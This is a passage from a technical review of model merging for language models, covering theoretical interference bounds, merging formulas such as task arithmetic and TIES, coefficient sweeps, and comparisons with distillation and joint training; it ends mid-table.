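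The best scale also depends on whether each task is sensitive to the other tasks' updates. If the two original losses are changed to (x − 1)² + y² and x² + (y − 1)², the experts are still at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their task vectors are at right angles. But the sum now has a loss of 1 on each task, the same as at the starting checkpoint, while the average has a loss of 0.5. No single model can solve both tasks, and the average has the lowest total loss.

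*Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) gives a general condition for when averaging is close to the best possible merge. For bowl-shaped losses, let τ̄ be the average task vector and define

v = mean of (H_t − H̄)(τ_t − τ̄).

Here H_t is the curvature of task t's bowl. The point with the lowest mean loss differs from the average by H̄⁻¹v, and the average's extra loss is ½vᵀH̄⁻¹v. In the original toy case this is 0.25, which is all of the average's loss. The extra loss is zero when all tasks have the same curvature, all task vectors are the same, or differences in curvature are uncorrelated with differences in the task vectors. The gradient account's error after two steps has the same form, with gradients in place of task vectors.

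### Linearised fine-tuning and weight disentanglement

In the original toy case, adding full updates works because each task ignores the parameter that the other expert changes. In 2023 Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a condition of this kind for neural networks, called weight disentanglement. It requires that, for an input x from task t,

f(x; θ₀ + c₁τ₁ + … + c_N τ_N) = f(x; θ₀ + c_t τ_t),

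where f stands for the model's output. On mathematics questions, only the mathematics expert's update may affect the answer. On inputs outside all the tasks, the merged model must behave like the starting checkpoint.

They connected this condition with linearised fine-tuning, which trains the linear approximation f(θ₀) + Jτ instead of the network itself. J, which holds the output's rates of change, stays fixed during training, so the effects of several updates on the output add up. Disentanglement also requires Jτ_j to be close to zero on inputs from every other task, which linearity does not guarantee. Ji and colleagues' example was perfectly linear, yet each expert harmed the other's task.

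Disentanglement also suggests how an average can preserve a skill with only a fraction of the update. Suppose the starting checkpoint gives a wrong answer a logit of 3 and the correct answer a logit of 2, and an expert raises the correct answer's logit to 8. If the output is linear and the other four updates have no effect, averaging the five experts raises that logit by 6/5, to 3.2. The correct answer then ranks first, with a probability of about 55% against the expert's 99%. The average has a much higher loss than the expert, but both would be correct on a benchmark that scores only the top answer. Scoring only the top answer does not help the average if the expert barely gets the answer right, or if a long solution needs many correct tokens in a row.

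Later work partly supports this idea. Zhou and colleagues, reasoning from optimisation instead of linearity, also conclude that experts close to the starting checkpoint are easier to merge. Moayedikia describes a method by Porrello and colleagues that encourages disentanglement during linearised fine-tuning. The method penalises updates for changing other tasks' outputs, and approximates the curvature so that a team does not need the other teams' data.

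The main limitation is that developers rarely linearise their models. In *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that the 2023 analysis applies only to linearised fine-tuning and does not cover experts trained with different settings. Ordinary fine-tuning may keep the weights close enough to their starting values for the approximation to hold, but the noise tests by Dufour and colleagues suggest that the margin is narrow, so this needs checking for each model.

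Some conflicts would remain even in a perfectly linear model. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that the total loss from merging is zero if the task vectors are orthogonal in a geometry that weights directions by how much they matter for each task. Some loss is unavoidable when tasks need different changes along the same directions. For example, no value of x minimizes both (x − 1)² and (x + 1)².

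### A bound on interference

Moayedikia turns these ideas into a bound on how much worse a merged model is than one of its experts. The bound assumes that the loss is smooth, that its curvature changes at a limited rate ρ, and that each expert is close to a minimum of its own loss, where the remaining gradient has length at most ε. The displacement from expert k to the merged model is

d_k = (c_k − 1)τ_k + (sum of c_j τ_j over all other experts).

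The term (c_k − 1)τ_k is the part of the expert's own update that the merge leaves out, and the sum is what the other experts add. The bound is

L_k(merged) − L_k(expert k) ≤ ½Ω_k + ε‖d_k‖ + (ρ/6)‖d_k‖³, where Ω_k = d_kᵀH_k d_k.

Here H_k is the curvature of task k's loss at the expert. In the original toy case, the average's displacement from the first expert is (−0.5, 0.5). The first task has a curvature of 2 along x and 0 along y, so ½Ω₁ = 0.25. The sum's displacement is (0, 1), which is entirely along y, so ½Ω₁ = 0. Both values equal the extra loss calculated earlier.

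For quadratic losses the agreement is always exact. A merge then stays within a tolerance δ of every expert's loss if and only if no Ω_k exceeds 2δ. The angle between two task vectors alone is therefore a poor predictor of interference. Interference also depends on how sensitive each task is to the other's vector, so task vectors at right angles can interfere and closely aligned ones can be harmless. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, has a coarser version that ignores direction and multiplies the squared distance by half the maximum curvature, again with a cubic remainder.

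Moayedikia tested the bound on 40 merges of the 15-parameter classifiers, and it held in all of them. When the merge added another expert's full update, the bound was typically 1.8 times the actual extra loss, and the curvature term ½Ω_k alone had a median error of 22%. When the merge added only a tenth of the update, the curvature term's median error was 2.9%.

The bound was much less useful for a real language model. Moayedikia fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four text-classification tasks and merged the experts in pairs with four formulas, using coefficients of 0.5 or 1. The true curvature was too large to compute, so the prediction used Adam's running averages of squared gradients instead. Predicted and actual extra loss had a rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Plain squared distance had a higher correlation, 0.39, and did better with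 all three random seeds. Most of the predictive power came from distinguishing between the two coefficients. The curvature-based prediction had a correlation of only 0.16 among merges with a coefficient of 0.5, and 0.04 among those with a coefficient of 1.

These merges also did not fit the bowl-shaped picture. With coefficients of 0.5, the mean extra loss was −0.01, so the merged models did about as well as the experts. In 73 of 240 tests, the merged model had a lower loss than the expert on held-out data, which is impossible if the expert is at the bottom of a bowl for that loss. The experts had minimised their loss on the training examples, and averaging may have undone some overfitting. The experiment does not show whether the poor predictions came from the crude substitute for curvature or from the quadratic approximation itself.

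Moayedikia also asks whether developers can limit interference while training the experts. The proposed method adds a penalty of (μ/2)(θ − θ₀)ᵀS(θ − θ₀) to each expert's loss, where S estimates the starting checkpoint's curvature. If the tasks' curvature is never more than κ times S, then

Ω_k ≤ (2κ/μ) × (|c_k − 1|√R_k + sum of c_j√R_j over all other experts)²,

where R_j is the amount by which training lowered expert j's loss. Each team can calculate its own R without seeing the other experts, so this is a limit that developers could know before merging. In the small classifiers it was 17 to 220 times too high. The best penalty reduced the merged model's loss only from 0.928 to 0.923, and stronger penalties made it worse because the experts learned less. In the BERT experiment the penalty was too weak to change the task vectors noticeably, so it remains untested on language models.

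### A bound that includes training settings

Li and colleagues study how the experts' training settings affect a merged model's performance on new data. They bound its excess error, which is its expected loss on new examples minus the lowest training loss any single model could reach on all the tasks together. The main assumptions are a smooth loss, limited gradient noise, and limited differences between the tasks' gradients. They also assume that a small gradient at the merged model implies a nearly optimal training loss. The merging coefficients must sum to 1, so the theorem covers averaging but not task arithmetic with a larger sum.

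For an equal-weight average the bound is

excess error ≤ (8(K + 1)η²/N) × sum of Tᵢ(σᵢ² + 3bᵢζᵢ²)/nᵢ + (2A + 1)E.

For expert i, Tᵢ is the number of training steps, nᵢ the number of examples, bᵢ the batch size, σᵢ² the gradient noise, and ζᵢ² the difference between its gradient and the mean gradient. K is the greatest curvature, A is a constant from the assumption about small gradients, and E bounds the squared gradient that remains after training. Unequal coefficients add a penalty. The sum measures how much the merged model depends on particular training examples. It rises with the number of steps and the square of the learning rate, and falls with more data. Li and colleagues conclude that longer training improves the merge until the increase in this sum outweighs the better fit.

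The derivation supports this conclusion less directly than it appears to. To obtain E, Li and colleagues set the learning rate η to √(N/T), where T is the mean number of steps. If every expert trains for T steps, η²T equals N, so training length drops out of the sum. The bound still grows with long training, but through a term in E proportional to N(T − 1)ζ². For eight tasks and 2,000 steps, this learning rate is about 0.06, while the standard rates in the experiments were 0.001 for one type of network and 0.00001 for the other.

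The experiments used thousands of image classifiers of two types, and each result for one type was averaged over 15 random groups of tasks. As Li and colleagues predicted, more training data improved the merged models, while higher learning rates and additional tasks made them worse. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 made every merge of one small network collapse. Training length was a weaker test of the theory. The loss rose with more steps for some networks and fell for others, and the theory allows both because the best length may lie on either side of the range tested.

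Developers could use the framework to decide which way to change a training setting. They cannot use it to predict whether a particular set of language experts will merge well, because nobody has measured its constants for such models and all the tests were on images.

### Limits on the number of experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, argue that each additional expert helps less than the one before and that beyond some number the gains become negligible. The proofs in Wang and colleagues' 2025 preprint assume experts trained as LoRA adapters, the pairs of small matrices described earlier. One argument treats the entries of each expert's update as random numbers with variance σ² and a correlation r between any two experts. The variance of an equal-weight average is then

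σ²(r + (1 − r)/N),

which approaches rσ² as N grows. If the variance must stay at least m above this limit, the number of experts can be at most σ²(1 − r)/m.

The formula correctly describes the size of the merged update, but it does not measure the quality of the model. With r = 0.1, the variance falls from 0.28σ² for five experts to 0.19σ² for ten, because the unrelated parts of the updates increasingly cancel. The preprint treats this reduction as the benefit of adding experts but does not derive a link to benchmark scores. In the toy case with separate tasks, the average gets worse because the update shrinks. The choice of m is also arbitrary, so the formula does not give a limit for a particular merge.

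A separate argument uses Gaussian width, which measures how far a set extends in a typical random direction. The set contains all parameter values whose loss is within a tolerance e of the merged model's. The preprint assigns one direction of curvature λᵢ to each expert and finds a width of about

√(2e × (1/λ₁ + … + 1/λ_N)).

The preprint infers that each expert adds less width than the last because the square root grows more and more slowly. This holds if the terms 1/λᵢ are roughly equal, but not in general. With curvatures of 1, 1/3 and 1/5, the running sums of 1/λᵢ are 1, 4 and 9, and their square roots are 1, 2 and 3, so every expert adds the same width. If the curvatures fall faster, each expert adds more than the last. The preprint itself suggests that later experts occupy directions of lower curvature, which is when the inference can fail.

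The proof of a threshold assumes that the number of non-zero parameters rises as experts join the merge. But a single LoRA adapter usually changes almost every entry of the matrices it modifies, so this number may hardly rise. Calculating the threshold also requires the curvature of a finished merge.

The preprint's experiments show gains levelling off. Wang and colleagues merged two to ten adapters for a model with 2 billion parameters. With one search method, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 11.8% with two experts to 15.8% with four, then slipped to 15.4% with ten. On common-sense questions, it peaked at 71.1% with six experts. With the other search method, however, performance at recognising emotions in dialogue was best with ten experts. Both methods search for combinations that score well on a chosen objective, so the results do not directly measure equal-weight averages.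 A plateau could also mean that the later experts contained little that was useful for these benchmarks.

### A limit from hidden states

In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on merging from the experts' hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Let D be the root-mean-square distance between the hidden states of the two experts that differ most on the same inputs. The hidden states of any merged model must then have a mean squared distance of at least D²/4 from those of one of these experts, because if two points are D apart, no third point can be closer than D/2 to both.

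Cao and colleagues call D²/4 the smallest attainable value, but that is true in general only for two experts. With three equally distant experts, the smallest value is D²/3. By their theorem, some weighted average has a squared distance of at most D²d/(2(d + 1)) from every expert, where d is the number of values in the hidden state. The paper's introduction contradicts the theorem by describing this upper limit as a lower limit. The guarantee requires hidden states to change linearly with the parameters. Cao and colleagues derive this linearity from linear mode connectivity, but a low loss between two models does not imply it.

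A distance between hidden states also does not have to lower a model's scores. A disentangled merge could match the mathematics expert on mathematics and the code expert on code. Its hidden states would still be far from the mathematics expert's on code and from the code expert's on mathematics, with no loss of skill.

The evidence for hidden-state distance as a practical measurement is stronger than the evidence for the theorem. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight experts built from a 3-billion-parameter language model, each trained on one text-classification task. Before merging, they measured the distances on five examples per task. Greater distances were associated with greater losses in score for four of five merging methods, including plain averaging. Neither conflicting signs nor the angle between task vectors was significantly related to the losses. In another group of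 eight experts, the worst loss was 71% of an expert's score. Replacing the expert flagged by hidden-state distance reduced the worst loss to 18% or 19%, depending on the replacement.

This makes hidden-state distance a plausible way to screen experts before a merge, though it gives a ranking rather than a predicted score. It may not apply to every merging method. Song and Zheng describe a 2026 analysis in which the measurements that predicted success overlapped by only 46.7% between merging methods. The direction of the relationship agreed in only 55.3% of cases, so a property that helps one kind of merge may hurt another.

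## Controlled comparisons of merging methods

The toy case with separate tasks suggests that an equal-weight average applies too little of each expert's update. Testing this on language models requires experts whose training is known, because models from public collections differ in quality, data and training method, and any of these could make one merge look better than another. Several research groups have therefore trained their own experts from one starting checkpoint and merged the same set in different ways, so that differences in score come from the merging formula and its coefficients.

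### Three attempts to reduce interference

Besides averaging and task arithmetic, these groups mostly tested formulas that edit the task vectors before combining them. Three of them recur.

TIES sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, then picks the sign with the larger total magnitude across the experts for each parameter. It averages only the remaining entries with that sign, so opposing changes no longer cancel.

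DARE randomly sets a fraction p of each task vector's entries to zero, on the theory that many of the changes fine-tuning makes are redundant. It divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which leaves the expected update unchanged.

DELLA also drops entries at random and rescales the rest, but it is more likely to drop small entries than large ones. It then averages the remaining entries that agree in sign, as TIES does.

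These formulas can change the size of an update as well as its content. In the earlier one-parameter example, three experts changed a parameter by +0.06, −0.03 and +0.03, and the equal-weight average raised it by 0.02. If TIES trims none of these entries, it picks the positive sign, averages 0.06 and 0.03, and raises the parameter by 0.045. If trimming leaves only the 0.06, TIES raises the parameter by 0.06. So TIES may beat plain averaging because it makes a larger update, not because it removes conflicts. Task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient is a fairer baseline, since tuning also adjusts the size of its update.

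### Experts trained from raw models

Cai and colleagues trained five experts from each of three pre-trained models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each expert trained for five epochs on between 180,000 and 334,000 example responses. Eight benchmarks covered competition mathematics, code, science, following instructions and tool use. The table gives the mean normalised score across the eight benchmarks, followed by the lowest normalised score.

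| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.663 / 0.512 | 0.778 / 0.505 | not run |
| Task arithmetic, 0.3 each | 0.908 / 0.472 | 0.961 / 0.466 | 0.506 / 0.142 |
| TIES | 0.819 / 0.454 | 0.940 / 0.515 | 0.355 / 0.132 |
| DARE | 0.890 / 0.464 | 0.941 / 0.471 | 0.565 / 0.152 |
| DELLA | 0.880 / 0.471 | 0.990 / 0.561 | 0.568 / 0.114 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 0.894 / 0.478 | 0.977 / 0.580 | not run |
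| On-policy distillation | 0.899 / 0.708 | 0.955 / 0.859 | not run |

Averaging and task arithmetic differ here only in total scale, 1 for the average and 1.5 for task arithmetic. On the 4B model, the larger scale raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 45.4% to 67.5%, close to the mathematics expert's 73.4%. One code benchmark rose from 27.8% to 48.2%, above the code expert's 44.4%. The other experts' updates may have helped with code, or the code expert's weights may have moved further than necessary. The science score hardly changed, from 51.3% to 51.4%, because the average was already within a point of the science expert.

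Cai and colleagues chose the coefficient of 0.3 by searching ten values between 0.1 and 1.0, including 0.2, which gives the equal-weight average. They compared candidates on 151 questions from the same benchmarks they used for the final scores. This favours every tuned method over the average, but the differences of 0.245 and 0.183 in the mean score are too large for it to be the main explanation.

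The more complex formulas had no consistent advantage over task arithmetic. TIES, DARE and DELLA each got 30 candidate settings instead of ten, yet all three did worse than task arithmetic on the 4B model. DELLA was the best merge on the 8B model, 0.029 ahead of task arithmetic. Localize-and-Stitch, which keeps the largest 40% of each task vector and averages the remaining entries, also beat task arithmetic on the 8B model, without any search. DARE used the same coefficient as task arithmetic, 0.3, so the two had the same expected update. DARE scored about 0.02 lower on both Qwen models and 0.06 higher on Llama. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so small differences like these are weak evidence.

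Fisher merging and RegMean, which use data to combine the weights, did worse still, with mean scores between 0.677 and 0.746 on the two Qwen models. Fisher merging averages the experts' parameters, weighting each by its estimated importance to its expert. RegMean chooses merged weights that keep each layer's outputs close to the experts' outputs.

None of the merges that Cai and colleagues chose for their main comparison kept most of the Qwen experts' tool-use skill. On the 8B model, task arithmetic scored 31.5% against the expert's 67.5%, similar to the 4B result given earlier. Its larger total scale did not help, since the plain averages scored slightly higher, at 33.8% and 34.1%. Fisher merging reached 45.1% on the 4B model, but its AIME 2024 score was only 39.8%. A different setting of Fisher merging kept most of the tool-use skill, scoring 57.9%, compared with 66.0% for the tool-use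 expert and about 30% for the other experts. In quick tests, however, three Fisher settings scored higher than a fourth on tool use but lower on mathematics and code. Cai and colleagues examined several properties of the updates, but none explained the loss of tool-use skill.

On Llama, every merge was worse than the matching expert on all eight benchmarks. Task arithmetic scored 10.8% on code against 21.8% for the expert, and 8.9% on tool use against 62.6%. The mathematics expert scored 21.0% on tool use, more than any of the six merges Cai and colleagues built from the Llama experts.

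### Ratio and total scale

Xie and colleagues tested a wider range of coefficients on experts trained with reinforcement learning. They used four models and two sets of three skills. The mixed set contains mathematics, instruction following, and database querying. The agent set contains the same database task, household tasks in a text-based simulation, and shopping on a simulated website. The agent skills overlap more because all three involve long sequences of actions.

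The next table shows mean recovery over the three skills on validation questions. All three experts have the same coefficient, so only the total scale varies. A dash means that no result was reported for that setting.

| Model | Skills | 1/3 each | 0.7 each | 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed | 46.9% | 75.6% | 34.1% |
| Ministral-3-3B | Mixed | 102.1% | 104.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Mixed | 95.3% | 119.6% | – |
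| Qwen3-8B | Mixed | 53.6% | 109.1% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Agent | 60.9% | 89.5% | – |
| Ministral-3-3B | Agent | 55.1% | 10.5% | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Agent | 41.7% | 14.9% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent | 50.1% | – | – |

Raising the total scale from 1 to 2.1 improved five of the seven merges that Xie and colleagues tested at both scales. The 95.3% figure for Qwen3.5-4B excludes the database task. On the other two skills, weighting each expert at 0.7 recovered 129.1%.

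The 109.1% recovery for Qwen3-8B overstates how well the merge did. The instruction-following expert had gained only 4.3 points over the starting checkpoint, so the merge's gain of about 6.5 points counts as 152% recovery. In mathematics, where the expert had gained 30.6 points, the merge recovered 73.9%. When the gains are pooled, coefficients of 0.7 still recover nearly twice as much as equal thirds, about 89% compared with 49%.

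Different skills need different amounts of their updates. On Qwen3-1.7B, Xie and colleagues tried four total scales with equal coefficients:

| Total scale | Following instructions | Mathematics | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 14.2% | 100.2% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 46.1% | 103.3% |
| 2.55 | 102.5% | −3.0% | 97.9% |
| 3 | 107.7% | −100.5% | 95.0% |

No single scale suited all three skills. The database skill needed only a third of its update, while instruction following kept improving up to a total scale of 3. Mathematics was best at 2.1 and then fell, ending about 30 points below the starting checkpoint.

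The collapse can also be abrupt when only one coefficient changes. On Qwen3-8B with mixed skills, Xie and colleagues set the instruction-following and database coefficients to 0.7 and the mathematics coefficient to 1.3, which gave a mathematics recovery of 82.9%. Raising the mathematics coefficient to 1.6 reduced this recovery to −117.8%, with the mathematics score about 36 points below that of the starting checkpoint, while instruction-following recovery stayed above 150%. TIES with the same three coefficients kept mathematics recovery at 92.4%. It discards half of each task vector's entries, so its update may have been small enough to avoid the collapse.

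The same sweep contains a direct example of interference. With the mathematics coefficient at 1.3, lowering the instruction-following coefficient from 0.7 to 0.5 raised mathematics recovery from 82.9% to 105.2%. Instruction-following recovery fell from 156.5% to 113.0%, which was still more than the expert's own gain.

A merge of agent skills can fail because the ratio between the experts' coefficients is wrong, even when their sum is suitable. On Ministral-3-3B, with a coefficient of 0.7 for each expert, recovery was 98.8% on the household skill, 15.0% on shopping and −82.2% on the database skill. Changing the coefficients to 1.00 for the database expert, 0.43 for the household expert and 0.61 for the shopping expert barely changed their sum (2.04 instead of 2.1), but it raised mean recovery from 10.5% to 72.4%, with no skill below 62%. On Qwen3.5-4B, coefficients of 1.25, 0.85 and 0.80,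 which sum to 2.9, recovered 70.7%, compared with 14.9% for 0.7 each. The larger sum helped there because the database expert had a larger share of it.

Equal coefficients did much better on mixed skills. On the three Qwen models, setting every coefficient to 0.7 came within six percentage points of the best merge of any kind in the reported sweeps. On Ministral-3-3B, it was 18 points below the best merge.

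In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested the ratio separately from the total scale, which they kept at 1. They merged a medical expert with an instruction-following expert, both fine-tuned from the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Medical coefficient | Instruction-following coefficient | Mean recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 76.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 86.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 84.8% |
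| 0.6 | 0.4 | 75.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 68.9% |

The equal-weight average was within two points of the best ratio. This supports equal weighting as a first guess when the experts have different skills, though five ratios for one pair of experts are a small sample.

Xie and colleagues also compared different formulas with identical coefficients, the cleanest test of whether editing the task vectors helps. On Ministral's agent skills, with coefficients of 1.00, 0.43 and 0.61, task arithmetic recovered 72.4% and TIES 72.9%. A variant of TIES that also discards the largest entries reached 76.1%. DELLA recovered only 43.2%, and DARE combined with TIES 48.8%. On Ministral's mixed skills, TIES and task arithmetic performed nearly the same, at 122.0% and 121.9%. TIES helped more by protecting against a bad coefficient, as in the mathematics collapse on Qwen3-8B, than by improving results with good ones.

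### How the starting checkpoint matters

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared eight merging methods across eight starting checkpoints, the base and instruction-tuned versions of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained five experts from each checkpoint, one each for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, code and safety.

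Merging worked better on larger models. The best methods reached a mean normalised score of about 0.8 on base models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, while the methods generally exceeded 0.9 on those with 8 or 9 billion. Scores were also above 0.9 when the experts started from instruction-tuned models. He and colleagues suggest that a longer shared training history keeps the experts closer together. But an instruction-tuned model may also do well on these tests before any merging, which would raise the normalised score.

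A weak base model cannot fully explain the poor Llama results in *FusionEval*. The best merge there scored only 0.568, while the best methods in *MergeBench* averaged about 0.8 across Llama-3.2-3B and a Gemma model. Cai and colleagues trained their experts on long written-out reasoning, which may have moved the experts' weights further apart. They also used harder tests, on which experts trained for other skills often scored close to zero, so a merge could not get a good normalised score from what the starting checkpoint could already do.

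In *MergeBench*, Localize-and-Stitch consistently ranked near the top, RegMean did well only on smaller models, and task arithmetic and TIES were in the middle. DARE tended to rank lower, and Fisher merging did badly in most settings. *MergeBench*'s lead author also led the development of Localize-and-Stitch, so the independent results from Cai and colleagues are a useful check. They found Localize-and-Stitch slightly behind task arithmetic on the 4B model and slightly ahead on the 8B model.

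He and colleagues found that searching for settings could take longer than the merging itself. TIES and DARE were slowest overall because they require tuning both the scale and the share of entries to keep. Plain averaging needs no search, and He and colleagues recommend trying it first. They also found that task arithmetic typically needed larger coefficients than averaging to do well on the five skills, which made the merged model lose more of the starting checkpoint's ability on unrelated tests.

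Merging gives a quite different result for tool use when the starting checkpoint already has some ability in every domain. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) starts with a Qwen3-4B model trained on 14 million examples covering many skills, including about 335,000 agent conversations, then uses reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into experts in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. Over nine benchmarks, the starting checkpoint averaged 48.0 points, and the experts, each scored in its own domain, averaged 60.2. The equal-weight average scored 53.7, a pooled recovery of 47%. Task arithmetic scored 60.2, a full recovery, and TIES scored 61.0. If task arithmetic used the same coefficient for all five experts, as it usually does, its whole advantage over averaging came from total scale.

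The next table compares tool use in three studies. Cai and colleagues did not report scores for their raw models, so the first two rows use the scores of experts in other skills to estimate the starting score.

| Starting checkpoint | Start | Tool-use expert | Equal-weight average | Task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Qwen3-4B | about 30 | 66.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 |
| Raw Qwen3-8B | about 29 | 67.5 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
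| Qwen3-4B trained to reason | 5.3 | 66.7 | 0.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on mixed skills | 50.1 | 59.1 | 53.2 | 59.3 |

The third row comes from Kim and colleagues, who used a harder test in which the model handles simulated customer-service calls. Their task arithmetic merge added the tool-use expert's update with a coefficient of 0.8 and four other experts' updates with smaller coefficients, for a total of 2.1. It recovered only 13% of the tool-use skill, so a small coefficient cannot be the only problem.

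Tool use survived merging in the last row, where the starting checkpoint could already call tools and reinforcement learning only had to improve the skill. In the other rows, fine-tuning on example responses had to teach much more. Both the starting checkpoint and the training method differ, so the comparison cannot separate their effects, but it does show that merging can preserve tool use.

### Merging against distillation and joint training

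Xie and colleagues took the best merge from each validation search, evaluated it on held-out tests, and compared it with distillation and with joint reinforcement learning on all three skills. These merges were tuned and mostly had unequal coefficients, so the results don't measure merging in equal thirds. Each cell gives recovery on the mixed skills, then on the agent skills.

| Model | Tuned merge | Distillation, recorded responses | Distillation, on-policy | Joint training |
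|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.2% / 88.3% | 94.7% / 98.3% | 96.9% / 96.8% | 92.3% / 101.9% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 99.7% / 77.6% | 95.5% / 95.1% | 97.0% / 97.9% | 93.2% / 92.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 101.8% / 86.8% | 98.6% / 96.4% | 97.8% / 95.9% | 103.5% / 102.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9% / 99.0% | 98.2% / 99.0% | 97.9% / 99.3% | 102.3% / 100.3% |
| Mean of all eight | 92.3% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 98.6% |

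On the largest model, merging was as good as either kind of distillation. On smaller models it was less dependable, particularly for agent skills. Xie and colleagues tried 64 merges of Ministral's agent experts and still got the lowest recovery in the table, whereas six merges were enough on Qwen3-8B. Differences between model families may explain part of the apparent effect of size, but mean recovery also rose from 87.3% on the smaller Qwen3 model to 99.0% on the larger one.

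The 26 GPU-hours given earlier for training Qwen3-8B on recorded responses exclude the time the experts took to generate those responses, about 14 GPU-hours for the mixed skills. For the agent skills, generation took 45 GPU-hours and training took 18, while on-policy distillation took 416. Even with generation included, on-policy distillation took about seven to ten times as many GPU-hours as training on recorded responses. Generation time therefore explains only part of the disagreement with Cai and colleagues about which kind of distillation is faster.

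Merging saves compute only if the experts already exist. The five experts in *To Mix or To Merge* took 15,779 GPU-hours to train, and on-policy distillation took another 1,452. Joint training took 10,051, which is 64% of the GPU-hours for the experts alone and 58% of the total with distillation. The jointly trained model averaged 61.2 points, compared with 61.0 for TIES and 61.6 for distillation. When each expert was limited to 200 training steps to make compute similar between the two approaches, joint training was ahead by 4.15 points.

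Joint training did, however, make the model worse at judging its own solutions, an ability these scores don't measure. In a test where each model judged its solutions after reading the reasoning behind them, the jointly trained model scored 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the starting checkpoint and 82.3 for the merged model.

Results conflict on whether merging or joint training causes more forgetting. In *MergeBench*, jointly trained models generally did better than merges on the five trained skills but lost more of their other abilities. Xie and colleagues found that merging reduced other abilities more, by an average of 2.7 points compared with 1.1 for joint training. They trained their joint model with reinforcement learning, which may disturb unrelated abilities less than training on example responses does.

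### Why the studies disagree about distillation

Cai and colleagues found that on-policy distillation outperformed distillation from recorded responses on all eight benchmarks, at both Qwen model sizes. Xie and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two methods. Kim and colleagues found that on-policy distillation on its own recovered only 42.8% of what five experts had learned. Differences in set-up explain much of the variation in these results.

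One difference between the studies is the state of the student before distillation. Cai and colleagues first trained their 4B student on a mixture containing 70% of every expert's data. The student then scored 63.7% on tool use, and distillation raised this only to 66.1%. Most of its advantage over merging on tool use therefore came from ordinary joint training. Kim and colleagues started their student from the experts' shared starting checkpoint, which scored 5.3% on their tool-use test, and distillation raised this only to 7.9%. When they instead started from their merge with a total scale of 2.1, the student scored 50.9% after distillation.

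How the experts were trained also affects how well their skills transfer. Kim and colleagues trained their finance and instruction-following experts by reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation transferred both skills almost completely. Their medical, legal and tool-use experts learned from example responses, and those skills transferred poorly. If the student's own responses never resemble the expert's, the expert's probabilities may give it little useful guidance. All the experts in Xie and colleagues' main comparison were trained by reinforcement learning from the student's own starting checkpoint, which is a favourable case for on-policy distillation. When they used 8-billion-parameter experts to teach agent skills to a 1.7-billion-parameter student, on-policy distillation recovered 73.3% and training on recorded responses recovered 99.3%, but the student trained on recorded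 responses lost 14.8 points on other tests.

Researchers may also have given distillation from recorded responses too little tuning. Xie and colleagues found that the learning rate alone could change the method's validation score by 11.3 points. Discarding the experts' incorrect responses added about 7 points of recovery to this method and at most 1.6 to the on-policy version. When they repeated four published comparisons with better settings for recorded responses, the lead of on-policy distillation shrank from between 5.5 and 34.3 points to between 0.1 and 2.8. In three of the four repeats, they chose settings on the same questions that produced the final scores, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Cai and colleagues used one learning rate for both kinds of distillation. It was lower than the rates Xie and colleagues found best for recorded responses on Qwen models, which may have lowered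 that method's scores.

The choice of summary score also affects how merging compares with other methods. On Cai and colleagues' 4B model, task arithmetic had a slightly higher mean normalised score than on-policy distillation but a much lower minimum. A developer who needs tool use would choose distillation, but one who needs only mathematics and code would get better results from the merge.

Merging and distillation can also work together. Kim and colleagues trained an equal-weight average of their five experts by on-policy distillation for 100 updates. At three points during training, they measured recovery on validation questions and added 0.3 of the task vector of each expert whose skill had recovered to 60% or less. The final model recovered 86.9%, compared with 53.8% without these additions. The tool-use expert's final coefficient was 1.1, and the total scale was 2.8. Applying the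 same total coefficients before distillation gave 79.0%, and adding them only after distillation from the starting checkpoint gave 23.3%.

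## Experiments on which experts can be merged

The comparisons so far mostly kept the experts fixed and varied the merging formula. Experiments that varied the experts suggest that an expert's training can matter as much as the formula. Developers usually stop training an expert when it does best on its own validation data, but stopping then does not always produce the best merged model.

### How long to train each expert

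Much of the evidence on training length comes from LoRA adapters, in which the update to each weight matrix is the product BA of two small matrices. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained LoRA experts in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual understanding and safety on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each expert, they found the training step with the lowest validation loss and saved eight copies, trained for from a quarter of that many steps to five times as many. They then merged the five experts at each length using five methods. One method was greedy soup, which adds experts one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the merged model's validation score.

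The equal-weight average did best with lightly trained experts. When the experts were trained for five times the usual length, it lost 14 to 23 points on average, and the 4-billion-parameter merge fell from 64.8% to 20.3% on mathematics. TIES did best with experts trained for 1.5 to 5 times the usual length, which added 2.5 to 8.7 points to its score. The table shows each merge's mean accuracy on the four skills other than safety, first with experts at their lowest validation loss and then with experts at the best training length tried.

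| Method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, usual length | 32.5 | 42.2 | 59.2 |
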